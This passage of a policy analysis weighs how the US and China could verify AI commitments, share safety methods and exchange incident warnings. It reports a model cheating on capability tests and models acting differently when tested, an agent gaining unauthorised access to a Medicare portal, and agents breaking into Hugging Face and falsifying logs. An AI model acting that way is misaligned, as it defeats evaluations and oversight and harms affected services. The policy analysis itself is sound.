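METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. METR concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, but it relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

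Suppose the United States and China had agreed to notify each other of any model with a time horizon above 100 hours. If the United States had not reported Sol, it could have honestly cited two of METR's three estimates in its defence, and China could have honestly cited the third as evidence of a breach.

Models may also recognise that someone is testing them and behave differently, so even a well-designed test can mislead.

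### What open weights reveal

Open-weight models are a partial exception, because outsiders can test them without the developer's help. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented American chips, so DeepSeek could not watch the tests or change the model during them. CAISI first repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests to check its setup, and got the same result.

DeepSeek's published scores suggested a gap of two months, while CAISI found a gap of eight. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and some of them used questions that are not public.

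| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Advanced science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Hacking challenges | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public | 44% | 60% | 78% |

DeepSeek's model nearly matches the American ones on mathematics and science tests whose questions are widely known, but falls well behind on the two tests that are not public. DeepSeek may have trained its model to do well on the well-known tests, or its training data may have contained some of the answers. It may also have published only its best results, as companies tend to do.

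CAISI combined the results with a method that psychologists use to mark exams. The method gives each model a capability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of answering correctly is 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − δ))), so it has an even chance when its capability equals the question's difficulty. CAISI then found the values that best fit all the answers. On its scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

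CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to look good, and the choice of tests affects the result. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI's figures show the gap widening, while those of the private firm Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, called the gap the smallest on record. Officials in each country can find a figure that suits them, but since the weights are public, a third country can run its own tests to see which figures are closer to the truth.

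Open weights mostly help Washington, because American officials can study the leading Chinese models in private, while Chinese officials can reach the leading American ones only through a service that the American company controls and can cut off. Officials also can't use open weights to learn about the next model, or whether the developer skipped safety tests while building this one. Chinese companies could also stop publishing their weights at any time.

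### How large would a secret project have to be?

Because a model's capability is hard to observe, a government might look for the chips and electricity needed to train it. How well this works depends on the size of the project, as a rough calculation can show.

To finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations needs about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of the rated speed of Nvidia's H200, the run needs about 145,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site needs about 200 megawatts. The building, power lines and cooling equipment would be hard to hide from satellites.

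If better methods allowed the same result with a tenth of the operations, the project would need about 14,500 chips and 20 megawatts, which is an ordinary size for a commercial data centre. A government willing to take 300 days instead of 100 would need only about 4,800 chips and 7 megawatts, making the project even easier to hide.

Published estimates of how soon AI methods could become ten times more efficient vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. A tenfold gain takes about 3.3 halvings, which would be 27 months at that rate, or anywhere from 17 months to almost four years across the interval. In January 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that efficiency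 was growing about fourfold a year, which would give a tenfold gain in 20 months, but nobody knows whether either rate will continue.

The secret project in this example would only match what a 200-megawatt site can do today. By then, a rival openly using 200 megawatts would have a better model. So efficiency gains make it easier to hide a model with a particular dangerous skill, such as designing a weapon, than to take the overall lead in AI secretly. An agreement that relied on counting chips would have to keep lowering its threshold, and would cover more ordinary data centres each time.

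A satellite image of a large site doesn't show what its chips are doing. The same 145,000 chips could be training a new model or answering questions from millions of users, and the customer renting them may be in another country. Tom's Hardware calls it an open secret that data centres elsewhere in Asia have rented compute to Chinese customers, so a count of the chips inside China would have missed some of the compute Chinese developers were using. DeepSeek is also trying to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, which would make American export records less useful for estimating its resources. Beijing can count American chips more easily, because American companies announce their largest data centres to investors, but it still can't download the models trained there.

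## What could partners check about each other all the same?

A state can check many promises about AI without knowing how capable its rival's models are. It can count buildings and chips, watch a model take an agreed test, or see whether a promised warning arrives. Some of these promises would be much easier to break in secret than others. The table ranks five of them from easiest to hardest to check. The ranking is a rough judgement, because nobody has published a measurement of how well these checks work against a state trying to hide something.

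| Commitment | What an inspector would look at | How a breach could go unseen | Tools in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare large data centres and chip stocks | Satellite images, electricity records, chip sales | Small or disguised sites, chips with no traced owner | Exist, and work best above 10 megawatts |
| Test models before release | The model's results on agreed tests | The developer submits a weaker model, or never releases its best one | Piloted between friendly parties |
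| Follow rules on declared training runs | Chip logs and training records | False records, or a run on undeclared chips | Some parts on sale, no complete system |
| Warn of serious incidents | Whether warnings match the incidents the other state finds for itself | Nobody outside the developer hears of the incident | Agreed, with the details still missing |
| Run no secret project or forbidden research | Staff, informants and suspicious sites | Small experiments leave almost no trace | Ordinary intelligence work |

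### Data centres and chips

In the simplest arrangement, each government would give the other a list of its large AI data centres and the number of chips in each. Inspectors would compare the list with satellite images, electricity records and chip makers' sales, then visit some sites to check serial numbers.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can get before outsiders stop noticing it. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machines, which look out of place on a building of 2,000 square metres. A site with a tenth of the computing power can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. With 100 chips, everything fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

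A program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection limit rests on this one test, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the test sites weren't disguised. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government that disguised a site might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult.

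Satellites would probably miss a secret project like the one in the earlier calculation, with 4,800 chips drawing 7 megawatts, so inspectors would have to find its chips through sales records. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. Most of these probably belong to small firms, but they are about 200 times as many as the project would need.

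New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. An arrangement would also have to cover China's own chip factories, which matter more as Chinese developers move to Huawei's chips.

Declaring sites would tell a rival where to aim its missiles, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same risk. They consider information about who owns chips much less sensitive than records of how a company uses them, because those records could contain the model itself.

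### Tests before release

Two partners could agree to run certain tests on every frontier model before its release. The developer doesn't want to hand over its model, and the testers may not want to share their questions. A test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon contains dangerous knowledge, and a developer that saw the questions could train its model to pass.

Confidential computing, a security feature of some recent AI chips, offers a way for one side to test the other's model without seeing the model or revealing the test questions. Both sides first read the program that will run the test. The developer then loads its model in encrypted form, and the testers load their questions the same way. The chip runs only the agreed program, releases only the agreed result, and signs that result to show which program produced it.

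*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration of this by Anthropic, Britain's AISI and the nonprofit OpenMined. Harack thinks companies and safety institutes could already use the method widely for commercial models. He would not rely on it to protect state secrets, because its designers were not trying to keep out governments as skilled at hacking as those of the United States or China.

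A cheating developer could submit a weaker model than the one it plans to release. This would be easy to catch with an open-weight model, because the testers would keep a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the model's file) that anyone could compare with the hash of the published file. But a closed model stays on its developer's servers, so outsiders would need trusted hardware there to know which model was answering. China could therefore prove more easily than the United States that it had released the model it tested.

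Nor would a rule about releases cover a model that the developer kept for its own use.

Neither government has offered the other anything like this, although both have some form of review at home. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an American executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. The scheme is voluntary and mainly concerns hacking. The government uses a classified test to decide which models the scheme covers, so Beijing could not tell whether an American company had skipped a review it should have had.

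### Declared training runs

Rules on training cover how a developer made a model, not just how it performs. Two governments might, for example, limit the computation in a training run or forbid certain training data. Most proposals for checking such rules build on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a Google DeepMind language model.

In Shavit's design, every AI chip would pause at random moments, copy the part of the model in its memory to the owner's storage and record a hash of the copy. The developer would keep a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. The developer would then have to produce a training record that leads to each hash. The two sides would test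 the record without exposing the developer's secrets, and the inspector would check whether the run it describes broke any rule.

With random sampling, inspectors need to check relatively few chips. Suppose each chip takes a copy every ten days on average. A chip used for a month then has a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one. If a company uses a tenth of its chips for a month-long forbidden run, inspecting 24 random chips gives a 90 per cent chance of catching it, whether the company owns ten thousand chips or a million. If it uses one chip in a hundred, inspectors need to check 242 for the same chance.

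Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could catch a training run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in a world with ten million chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency had about 280 inspectors at the time. The world now has twice as many chips, which would double the work, but frontier runs have also grown, and larger runs are easier to catch. On his other assumptions, ten inspectors would be enough to catch a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

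The equipment is a much bigger obstacle than the staff. Many older chips lack the security features that the design requires. Chips also run other heavy computations, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish these from training. Until someone found one, owners would have to exempt some of their chips. He presented his scheme as an outline with several problems to solve before governments could install it.

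Baker and colleagues looked for ways to avoid depending on any one device. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself:

- security features inside the chips
- taps on the cables between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Governments could use the last three with little preparation. A determined state could probably evade the first three until engineers solve many research problems. For example, inspectors would need sensors that neither side could secretly alter, and a small computing centre that both sides trusted to analyse the data.

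Inspectors need to establish that the declared work took place, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A partner that cheats will do so wherever it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, the whole arrangement has about a 20 per cent chance of catching a cheat, and better chip logs would not raise that chance.

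*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes another use for fingerprints. Special hardware in each data centre would record fingerprints of the computations while they run. Later, the owner would bring the original data to a neutral data centre that both states oversee, though nobody has built such a centre. The fingerprints would show whether the data are genuine, an agreed program would check the data against the rules, and only the verdict would leave the centre.

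Harack and colleagues also estimated what states could verify in July 2025 and what they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Type of agreement | July 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
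| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

The "yes" for data centres is encouraging because Harack and colleagues reached it under pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small sites. But it depends on governments paying for the work, and the proposals of 2026 suggest that much of that work is still at the design stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that cloud companies already use chips that can prove what software they are running. These chips are still well short of being able to resist attack by a state that has them in its own building, though they are improving. Some researchers want several parties to approve a large training run with cryptographic keys before it can start, but no one has built a prototype.

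*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world, instead of fitting devices to every chip. Inspectors would then have far fewer places to guard, but the method would not help them find a data centre that the owner had not declared.

### Secret projects and research methods

Promises not to do certain research are the hardest to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that might help, from code reviews to sting operations. Scher favours an international halt and has good reason to want these measures to work, but he says he is uncertain how easy verification would be.

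Scher's main difficulty is that research can need very little equipment. He cites a study of the technical advances behind the large models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these advances with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s draw about as much electricity as three kettles, and Scher knows of no method that could find every group of chips that small.

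However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want more chips. If it used a declared data centre, inspectors reviewing the training code there might notice an undisclosed method. The team could avoid this by training at a hidden site as well.

Other evidence would have to come from people. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. With 500 members, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99 per cent, but with 20 it is only 18 per cent. Even 1 per cent may be too high in a country that punishes informants' relatives, which is why Scher suggests offering asylum to whole families. He also suggests rewards like those of the US financial regulator, which has paid whistleblowers over $2 billion since 2010.

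Inspectors could also ask to search a suspicious building at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand such a search in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. A government that asked for a search and found nothing would look foolish or hostile, and might face the same demand in return.

This kind of evidence may become scarcer. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and Scher expects that a secret project will eventually need chips but hardly any people. It would then have fewer members who might talk, so inspectors would depend even more on finding the chips.

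### How fast would a warning arrive?

Warning another country about an accident requires much less than letting it inspect a data centre. The United States and China have already agreed to set up an incident channel, but they have not agreed what information it should carry. For a warning to reach the other country, the developer has to notice the incident and tell its own government. That government then has to judge how serious the incident is and decide to pass the warning on.

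On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported this to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. The company took at least six weeks to learn of the access, which it did in August, and then another 10 to 40 days to report it. Australia is a close American ally, so the delay did not come from US government doubts about helping a rival.

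Developers may struggle to notice incidents because their own records can be false. VOA reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. A company that relied on those logs could have honestly told its government that nothing had happened.

The next delay could come from how the government is organised. Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority in both capitals. In Washington, CAISI knows the most about testing frontier models but is not a regulator. The security agencies have more power but less experience with such models. In Beijing, warnings that go through the internet regulator can reach the top leadership quickly, but the foreign ministry, which speaks to other countries, lacks the technical staff to assess them. A foreign diplomat who received an urgent warning might first have to find out which office could understand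 it.

The two governments would also need to agree on what counts as serious. The Medicare case involves the unauthorised access that Paul Triolo expects to trigger a warning, but it would meet Kyle Chan's test of serious harm only if the access did real damage. A low threshold would produce many minor reports, but it would give officials practice in using the channel. The governments could require a brief report of any intrusion and an immediate call when lives or vital services are at risk.

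The partners could build on an existing risk scale. In September 2025, China's national cybersecurity standards committee published a framework that grades AI risks, including hacking, weapons and loss of control. Asia Society considers it a natural starting point for technical talks. The channel would need technical staff, as Triolo recommends, and people who stay in their posts, as Asia Society stresses. The 2024 Geneva talks relied on generalists and did not continue after the American presidency changed hands.

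Triolo also told VOA that whether the channel survives tense periods would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A warning could reveal a weakness in the developer's defences or how the government discovered the incident. A short message that names the affected system and the action needed would avoid most of this, and the governments could discuss causes later.

A partner can't easily prove that the other side withheld a warning. If the accident stayed inside a laboratory, nobody abroad would know there was anything to report. If it affected the partner's own systems, the partner might discover it on its own and ask why no warning came. If the partner finds one in four such incidents, a government that hid a single incident would probably go undetected, but a government that hid ten would have a 94 per cent chance of being caught at least once.

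The Medicare case shows that discovering an unreported incident does not prove a partner concealed it. If Australia had discovered the access in July, it might have suspected a cover-up, although OpenAI did not yet know about it. A fair rule would count the reporting deadline from when the developer learns of an incident and require the developer to record when it did. Even then, a government could avoid its duty to report by encouraging companies not to look too hard for incidents.

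### Which places are still credible when breaches are hard to see?

In the worked game, preventing a race required a benefit of 5 when the chance of detection was one in five. Hiding an accident is usually worth much less than winning a race. If it is worth 0.2 points instead of 1, a benefit of 1 is enough to prevent it at the same chance of detection. An incident channel can therefore work with much weaker checks than a promise to slow down.

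Expert dialogues and observer seats are credible because the rival promises almost nothing it could secretly break. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told VOA that the easiest step for the two governments is to discuss how each sees the risks. Such talks need no inspectors, but they also provide little assurance.

A partnership council could do more if it dealt mainly with things both sides can see. Each government could declare its largest data centres, and the other could ask about a site missing from the list. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to doubtful evidence in stages, starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation and, if necessary, a temporary halt at the site. A council that meets regularly would be well suited to the early stages, which should resolve most false alarms.

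A state that has no seat on a body can credibly commit to its rules only if outsiders can detect breaches. If a rule required developers to publish test results for every released model, outsiders could see whether they had done so. Outsiders could check a limit on training only if the state let inspectors in, which it might refuse to do for a body in which it had no say.

Full membership adds votes and access to shared papers, but it doesn't make a hidden data centre easier to find. If members had a one-in-twenty chance of discovering a secret project, membership would have to be worth 20 points to deter one, five times what mutual restraint is worth in the game. A government that kept its promise then would be relying on its rival's goodwill. If it misjudged that goodwill, it would fall behind without knowing why.

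## What can be shared with a rival without strengthening it?

To check each other's AI work or exchange warnings, two rivals must each reveal something about how they keep AI safe, and this may help the other compete. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research institute, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers that get better ratings. A developer can use RLHF to make a model refuse dangerous requests, but also to make the model more useful or more loyal to a ruling party.

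Joint work can also help spies, because scientists who work together visit each other's laboratories and learn who knows what. The United States faced both problems when it considered helping its rivals keep their nuclear weapons safe.

### Locks for nuclear warheads

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. The weapon won't arm without a code held by a higher authority, so a thief or mutinous officer who seizes the weapon can't set it off. The lock doesn't make the weapon more powerful. The United States had good reason to want such locks in Soviet weapons, since a rogue Soviet officer might well have fired at Americans.

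In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines why the United States shared this kind of technology with some nuclear states and not others.

| Recipient | What the United States shared | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The basic design of early permissive action links | The design of the warheads they protected |
| Russia, 1990s | Ways to guard and keep track of nuclear material, through close contact between laboratories | Warhead designs |
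| China, 1980s and 1990s | Ways to guard and keep track of nuclear material | Permissive action links |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Help with physical security, such as equipment and training | Permissive action links |

Ding's explanation is largely about complexity. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites his study for the point that early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Competent Soviet engineers could work out the rest. Later locks were more deeply integrated into the warhead, so explaining how to fit one meant discussing how the warhead worked. Engineers also needed tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't easily write down. Passing that on takes long contact between experts, who have to know each other well enough to judge what they can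 safely say.

RAND similarly concludes that earlier contact between experts helped the United States share with the Soviet Union, while a lack of contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan. American officials also worried that if Pakistan's leaders had better control over their weapons, they might keep them readier to fire, which could increase the overall risk. The same risk compensation can make a partial safety advance backfire in the race model of Stafford and colleagues.

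China asked the United States for nuclear weapon locks in the early 1980s. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China's test site and took the request back to Washington. Officials at the Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't allow it. That argument is stronger for Pakistan than for China, because the treaty's ban on assistance is meant to prevent new nuclear powers, and China counts as an existing one. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues thought China might have got help with the locks from Russia. If so, the refusal didn't keep the technology from China for long.

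### The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped start its exchanges with Russia and China, so he is well informed but not neutral. After the Soviet Union broke up, American laboratories worked directly with Russian ones to keep nuclear material secure. The two sides also did basic science together, largely as equals. China had far less experience of nuclear testing, so it had more to learn from the Americans than Russia did.

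The US government approved an exchange with China in July 1994. Chinese weapons scientists wanted to work on basic physics and were also interested in making warheads safer, but the State Department limited the exchange to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Officials from six parts of the government supervised it. Workshops began in 1996. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine different technologies into one system for protecting nuclear material.

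American visitors learned a good deal as well. Agnew had brought home rock samples from the test site. Los Alamos wanted them because the type of rock affects how seismic waves from an explosion travel. Three of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990 worked in or with foreign intelligence, and Hecker says the Chinese knew that only the other two were full-fledged weapons scientists. The Chinese still kept some things secret. While Hecker was visiting their main weapons laboratory in October 1994, they carried out a nuclear test elsewhere that he knew nothing about.

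The exchange ended because of the Cox Report. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. The committee later investigated the nuclear laboratories too. In 1995 an informant had given the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an American warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. After newspapers reported this in early 1999, American agencies discouraged contact with Chinese scientists, and China cut its ties with the Department of Energy's laboratories.

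Nobody has shown that the secrets leaked through the exchange. Its workshops can't have been the source of what the informant revealed in 1995, because they hadn't started by then. But Chinese weapons scientists had visited Los Alamos in 1988, so the dates don't rule out a leak through earlier contact. Prosecutors held Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, in solitary confinement but never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to mishandling restricted information, and Hecker still considers his security violations egregious.

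In April 1999, a government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to improve its own designs than to copy American ones. It also called for a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, which it said could help with safety and nonproliferation.

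Starting in 2003, the Bush administration tried to revive the exchange. Qian Shaojun, the general in charge of China's nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, the American official responsible for the laboratories, could get his colleagues to agree that it had been legal but not that it was beneficial, and the exchange never resumed.

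According to Hecker, Chinese scientists were more interested in how Americans organised and staffed their weapons research than in specific secrets. China later rebuilt its own weapons laboratories along American lines. He uses this to argue against the popular view that China acquired a modern arsenal simply through theft. A critic of sharing could reply that, if Hecker is right, the rules on classified information protected the less valuable part of what the Americans knew. However, much of what they knew about organising and staffing research was public, and Chinese students could learn about American research at American universities. China also worked with Russia's weapons laboratories from the early 1990s until at least 2020, mainly on science relevant to weapons. Ending the American exchange deprived Washington of a rare view of China's programme but did not cut China off from foreign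 expertise.

Americans and Chinese resumed work on civilian nuclear security, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics they improved the protection of radioactive material at 11 facilities near Olympic venues. Methods for guarding this material were easy to share because they help keep it from terrorists and contribute almost nothing to building a warhead. Stanford University continued technical work with Chinese nuclear experts between 2014 and 2020. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) reports that this work included security against terrorism. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation. In July 2026, NTI helped host a meeting of American and Chinese experts near Beijing to continue discussions.

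### Which AI safety work is easiest to share?

Safety is harder to separate from capability in an AI model than in a warhead. Many AI safety methods change the model itself, whereas a lock or a guarded storeroom is separate from the part of a warhead that explodes.

Bucknall and colleagues name four risks of working on AI safety with a rival. The work could advance the most capable AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities. It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead. It could expose secrets about things other than AI, such as weak points in the computer networks researchers are trying to protect. A hostile partner could also use the work to do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in software both sides rely on.

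They then rate four kinds of work against these risks.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival gain ground | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
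| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification is a good candidate for sharing because it mostly confirms a claim that someone has already made. A device that proves how much compute a training run used doesn't make the resulting model any better. The partners can also decide in advance what a check will reveal, as the Open Skies Treaty members did when they agreed on the camera resolution allowed on their observation aircraft. Rivals have developed such methods together before. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped the two governments make progress on arms control.

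The main danger is that a partner could build in a weakness and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the system in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Some methods also require detailed knowledge of a country's chips or data centres. Developing a method together is still safer than using it, because the partners can test it on an ordinary model in a neutral laboratory before either has to open a sensitive site.

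Shared protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a list of steps to take when a model crosses a danger threshold. They score best because they mostly record what both sides already know. Negotiations may still be difficult despite the low rating for harm, because states can push for standards that favour their own companies.

If the United States shared protocols for protecting a model's weights from theft, Chinese companies could make their weights harder for terrorists to steal. But the weights would also be harder for American spies to steal, and those spies might be Washington's best source on a secret Chinese project.

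Infrastructure includes testing software and shared computing centres. A partner could divert a computing centre's chips to its own projects, although the others might notice. Much testing software is already public, including Inspect, from Britain's AISI, so sharing it gives away nothing. Evaluations can be more sensitive, because testers look for ways to draw out a model's best performance, and a developer can use the same techniques to improve its product. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers later put that instruction into their products.

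These ratings are judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues don't compare the benefits of each area. They chose areas where cooperation had already begun or had prominent supporters. Their selection leaves out much of the research on how to train a model to behave safely, where the overlap with capability is probably greatest. So the lack of any "high" rating doesn't mean that AI safety research in general is safe to share.

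### Is nontechnical work safer?

RAND instead advises the United States to consider avoiding technical cooperation with China and to focus on subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. One of its examples of technical cooperation is work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers pursue it mainly to show that a system is safe, but a few of their discoveries have led to more efficient designs. Such designs would be especially useful to Chinese developers, who have trouble buying advanced chips.

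RAND also worries about risk compensation. An army that trusts its AI more may use it where a remaining fault could start a crisis. Nontechnical advice can also have this effect, though it is less likely to reveal the most sensitive details.

Incident reporting is one area where the United States could learn from China. When RAND published its commentary in January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some kind of incident reporting, while Americans were still debating how to design such a system. Without disclosing anything about a model's design, China could explain what companies report, which reports prove useful and how officials handle them.

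The two analyses mostly agree about protocols and incident reporting but differ on verification, technical work that Bucknall and colleagues consider relatively safe. Their approach is more useful here, because whether work is technical is a poor guide to what a rival could do with it. For example, a device for counting chips doesn't improve anyone's model, even though it is technical, and a nontechnical list of hospitals that an AI attack could shut down would be dangerous to hand over. RAND's caution makes more sense for tests of dangerous abilities, where a useful exchange can easily reveal too much.

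### What would a partner learn from a biology test?

Suppose the United States has a test of whether a model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon, and wants China to test its own models to the same standard. The United States could share the method, the questions or the results, and China would learn something different from each.

The method covers how to choose questions, grade answers and decide what score is too high. Most of this is ordinary good practice, and Chinese testers could use it to write their own questions. The sensitive part is how testers get the best performance out of the model. The Americans could describe in general terms how much effort testers should put in and keep their most effective techniques private. The Chinese test might then underestimate what some models can do, so the two sides would need to set a lower danger threshold.

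The questions are much riskier to share. To write them, experts have to decide which steps in making a weapon are hardest, so a weapons programme could use a full set to see where to concentrate. Sharing the correct answers would be riskier still. A developer could also use the questions to train the dangerous ability into its model. China wouldn't need to see the questions if the two sides used the confidential computing described earlier, though they would still have to trust the chips and agree on who wrote the test.

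How much the results reveal depends on their detail and on whose model they describe. If the Americans told China only that an American model had crossed the threshold, China would learn that the model was dangerous but not how it worked. A list of the requests that got past the model's safeguards would be a guide to misusing it. Results for a Chinese model would help its developer fix the problem, but China's armed forces would also learn that the model was worth using for weapons research.

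Even a pass or fail result becomes informative if a developer can request it often enough. A developer trying to build the dangerous ability could submit many versions of a model and keep the ones that failed. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a test can guide someone in this way. Limiting the number of submissions would make the test less useful for this purpose, but an honest developer needs at least one retest to show that a repair has worked.

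A sensible first exchange would therefore include the general method, a few harmless sample questions and a pass or fail result for each model. The two sides could practise with ordinary biology questions on an open-weight model, like the one used in the Network's joint tests. If they got different scores on these, they would have no reason to trust matching scores on dangerous questions.

### When is a rival's safety worth the cost?

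The best argument for sharing is that a rival's accident can harm everyone. A pathogen made with a Chinese model could reach the United States within days, and an American AI agent that escapes its controls could break into Chinese hospitals. If sharing a safety method prevents such an accident, the state that shared it also protects its own people.

A state can roughly estimate whether sharing a safety method with a rival is worth the advantage it would lose. Suppose an accident in the rival country would do 100 points of damage to the state. If the rival deploys ten risky systems a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of causing an accident, the expected damage is 20 points a year. A method that halves the risk would prevent 10 points of that damage, so it is worth sharing if the state loses less than 10 points of advantage a year.

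If the method makes the rival confident enough to deploy 15 systems instead of 10, the saving falls to 5 points. If it deploys 20, there is no saving. The benefit also depends on how many accidents cross borders. If only one in five does, the 5-point saving shrinks to 1 point, and even a small military advantage for the rival would outweigh it.

People who favour sharing often add that China's researchers would soon discover the same methods. RAND accepts that there is some truth in this but replies that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if progress speeds up. Early discovery reduces both the benefit of sharing and the advantage lost by it. If China would find a method in six months anyway, sharing it today makes Chinese AI safer six months sooner but gives up six months of American advantage. Sharing is then justified only if the danger of an accident in those months is greater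 than the value of the lead.

The case for sharing is therefore strong when an accident would spread abroad and the information does little to improve a model. A warning that AI agents sometimes falsify their own logs, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did, meets both conditions. It would let Chinese companies check their systems for the same problem without helping them build stronger systems. Methods for making AI reliable enough to choose military targets fail the second condition badly. Interpretability research falls in between, since nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will also make models cheaper to train.

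China's calculation is different because its models are mostly behind American ones. It has fewer technical secrets that American companies would want, and a new kind of accident is more likely to happen first with an American model, so China has good reasons to exchange safety methods. But it also has reason to fear that visiting experts will study more than safety, as some of the Americans who visited its nuclear test site presumably did.

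A rival keeps what it has learned even if relations break down, so a state should judge a disclosure by how much it would help the rival if the partnership ended the next day.

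## Should a rival be invited early, late or not at all?

A government that knows what it can safely share must still decide whether and when to invite its rival. It could bring the rival in while the rules are still being written, settle them with its allies first, or keep the rival out and rely on its lead or on threats. Most people on all sides of this argument think AI could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about whether waiting makes a good agreement more likely.

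### The case for an early invitation

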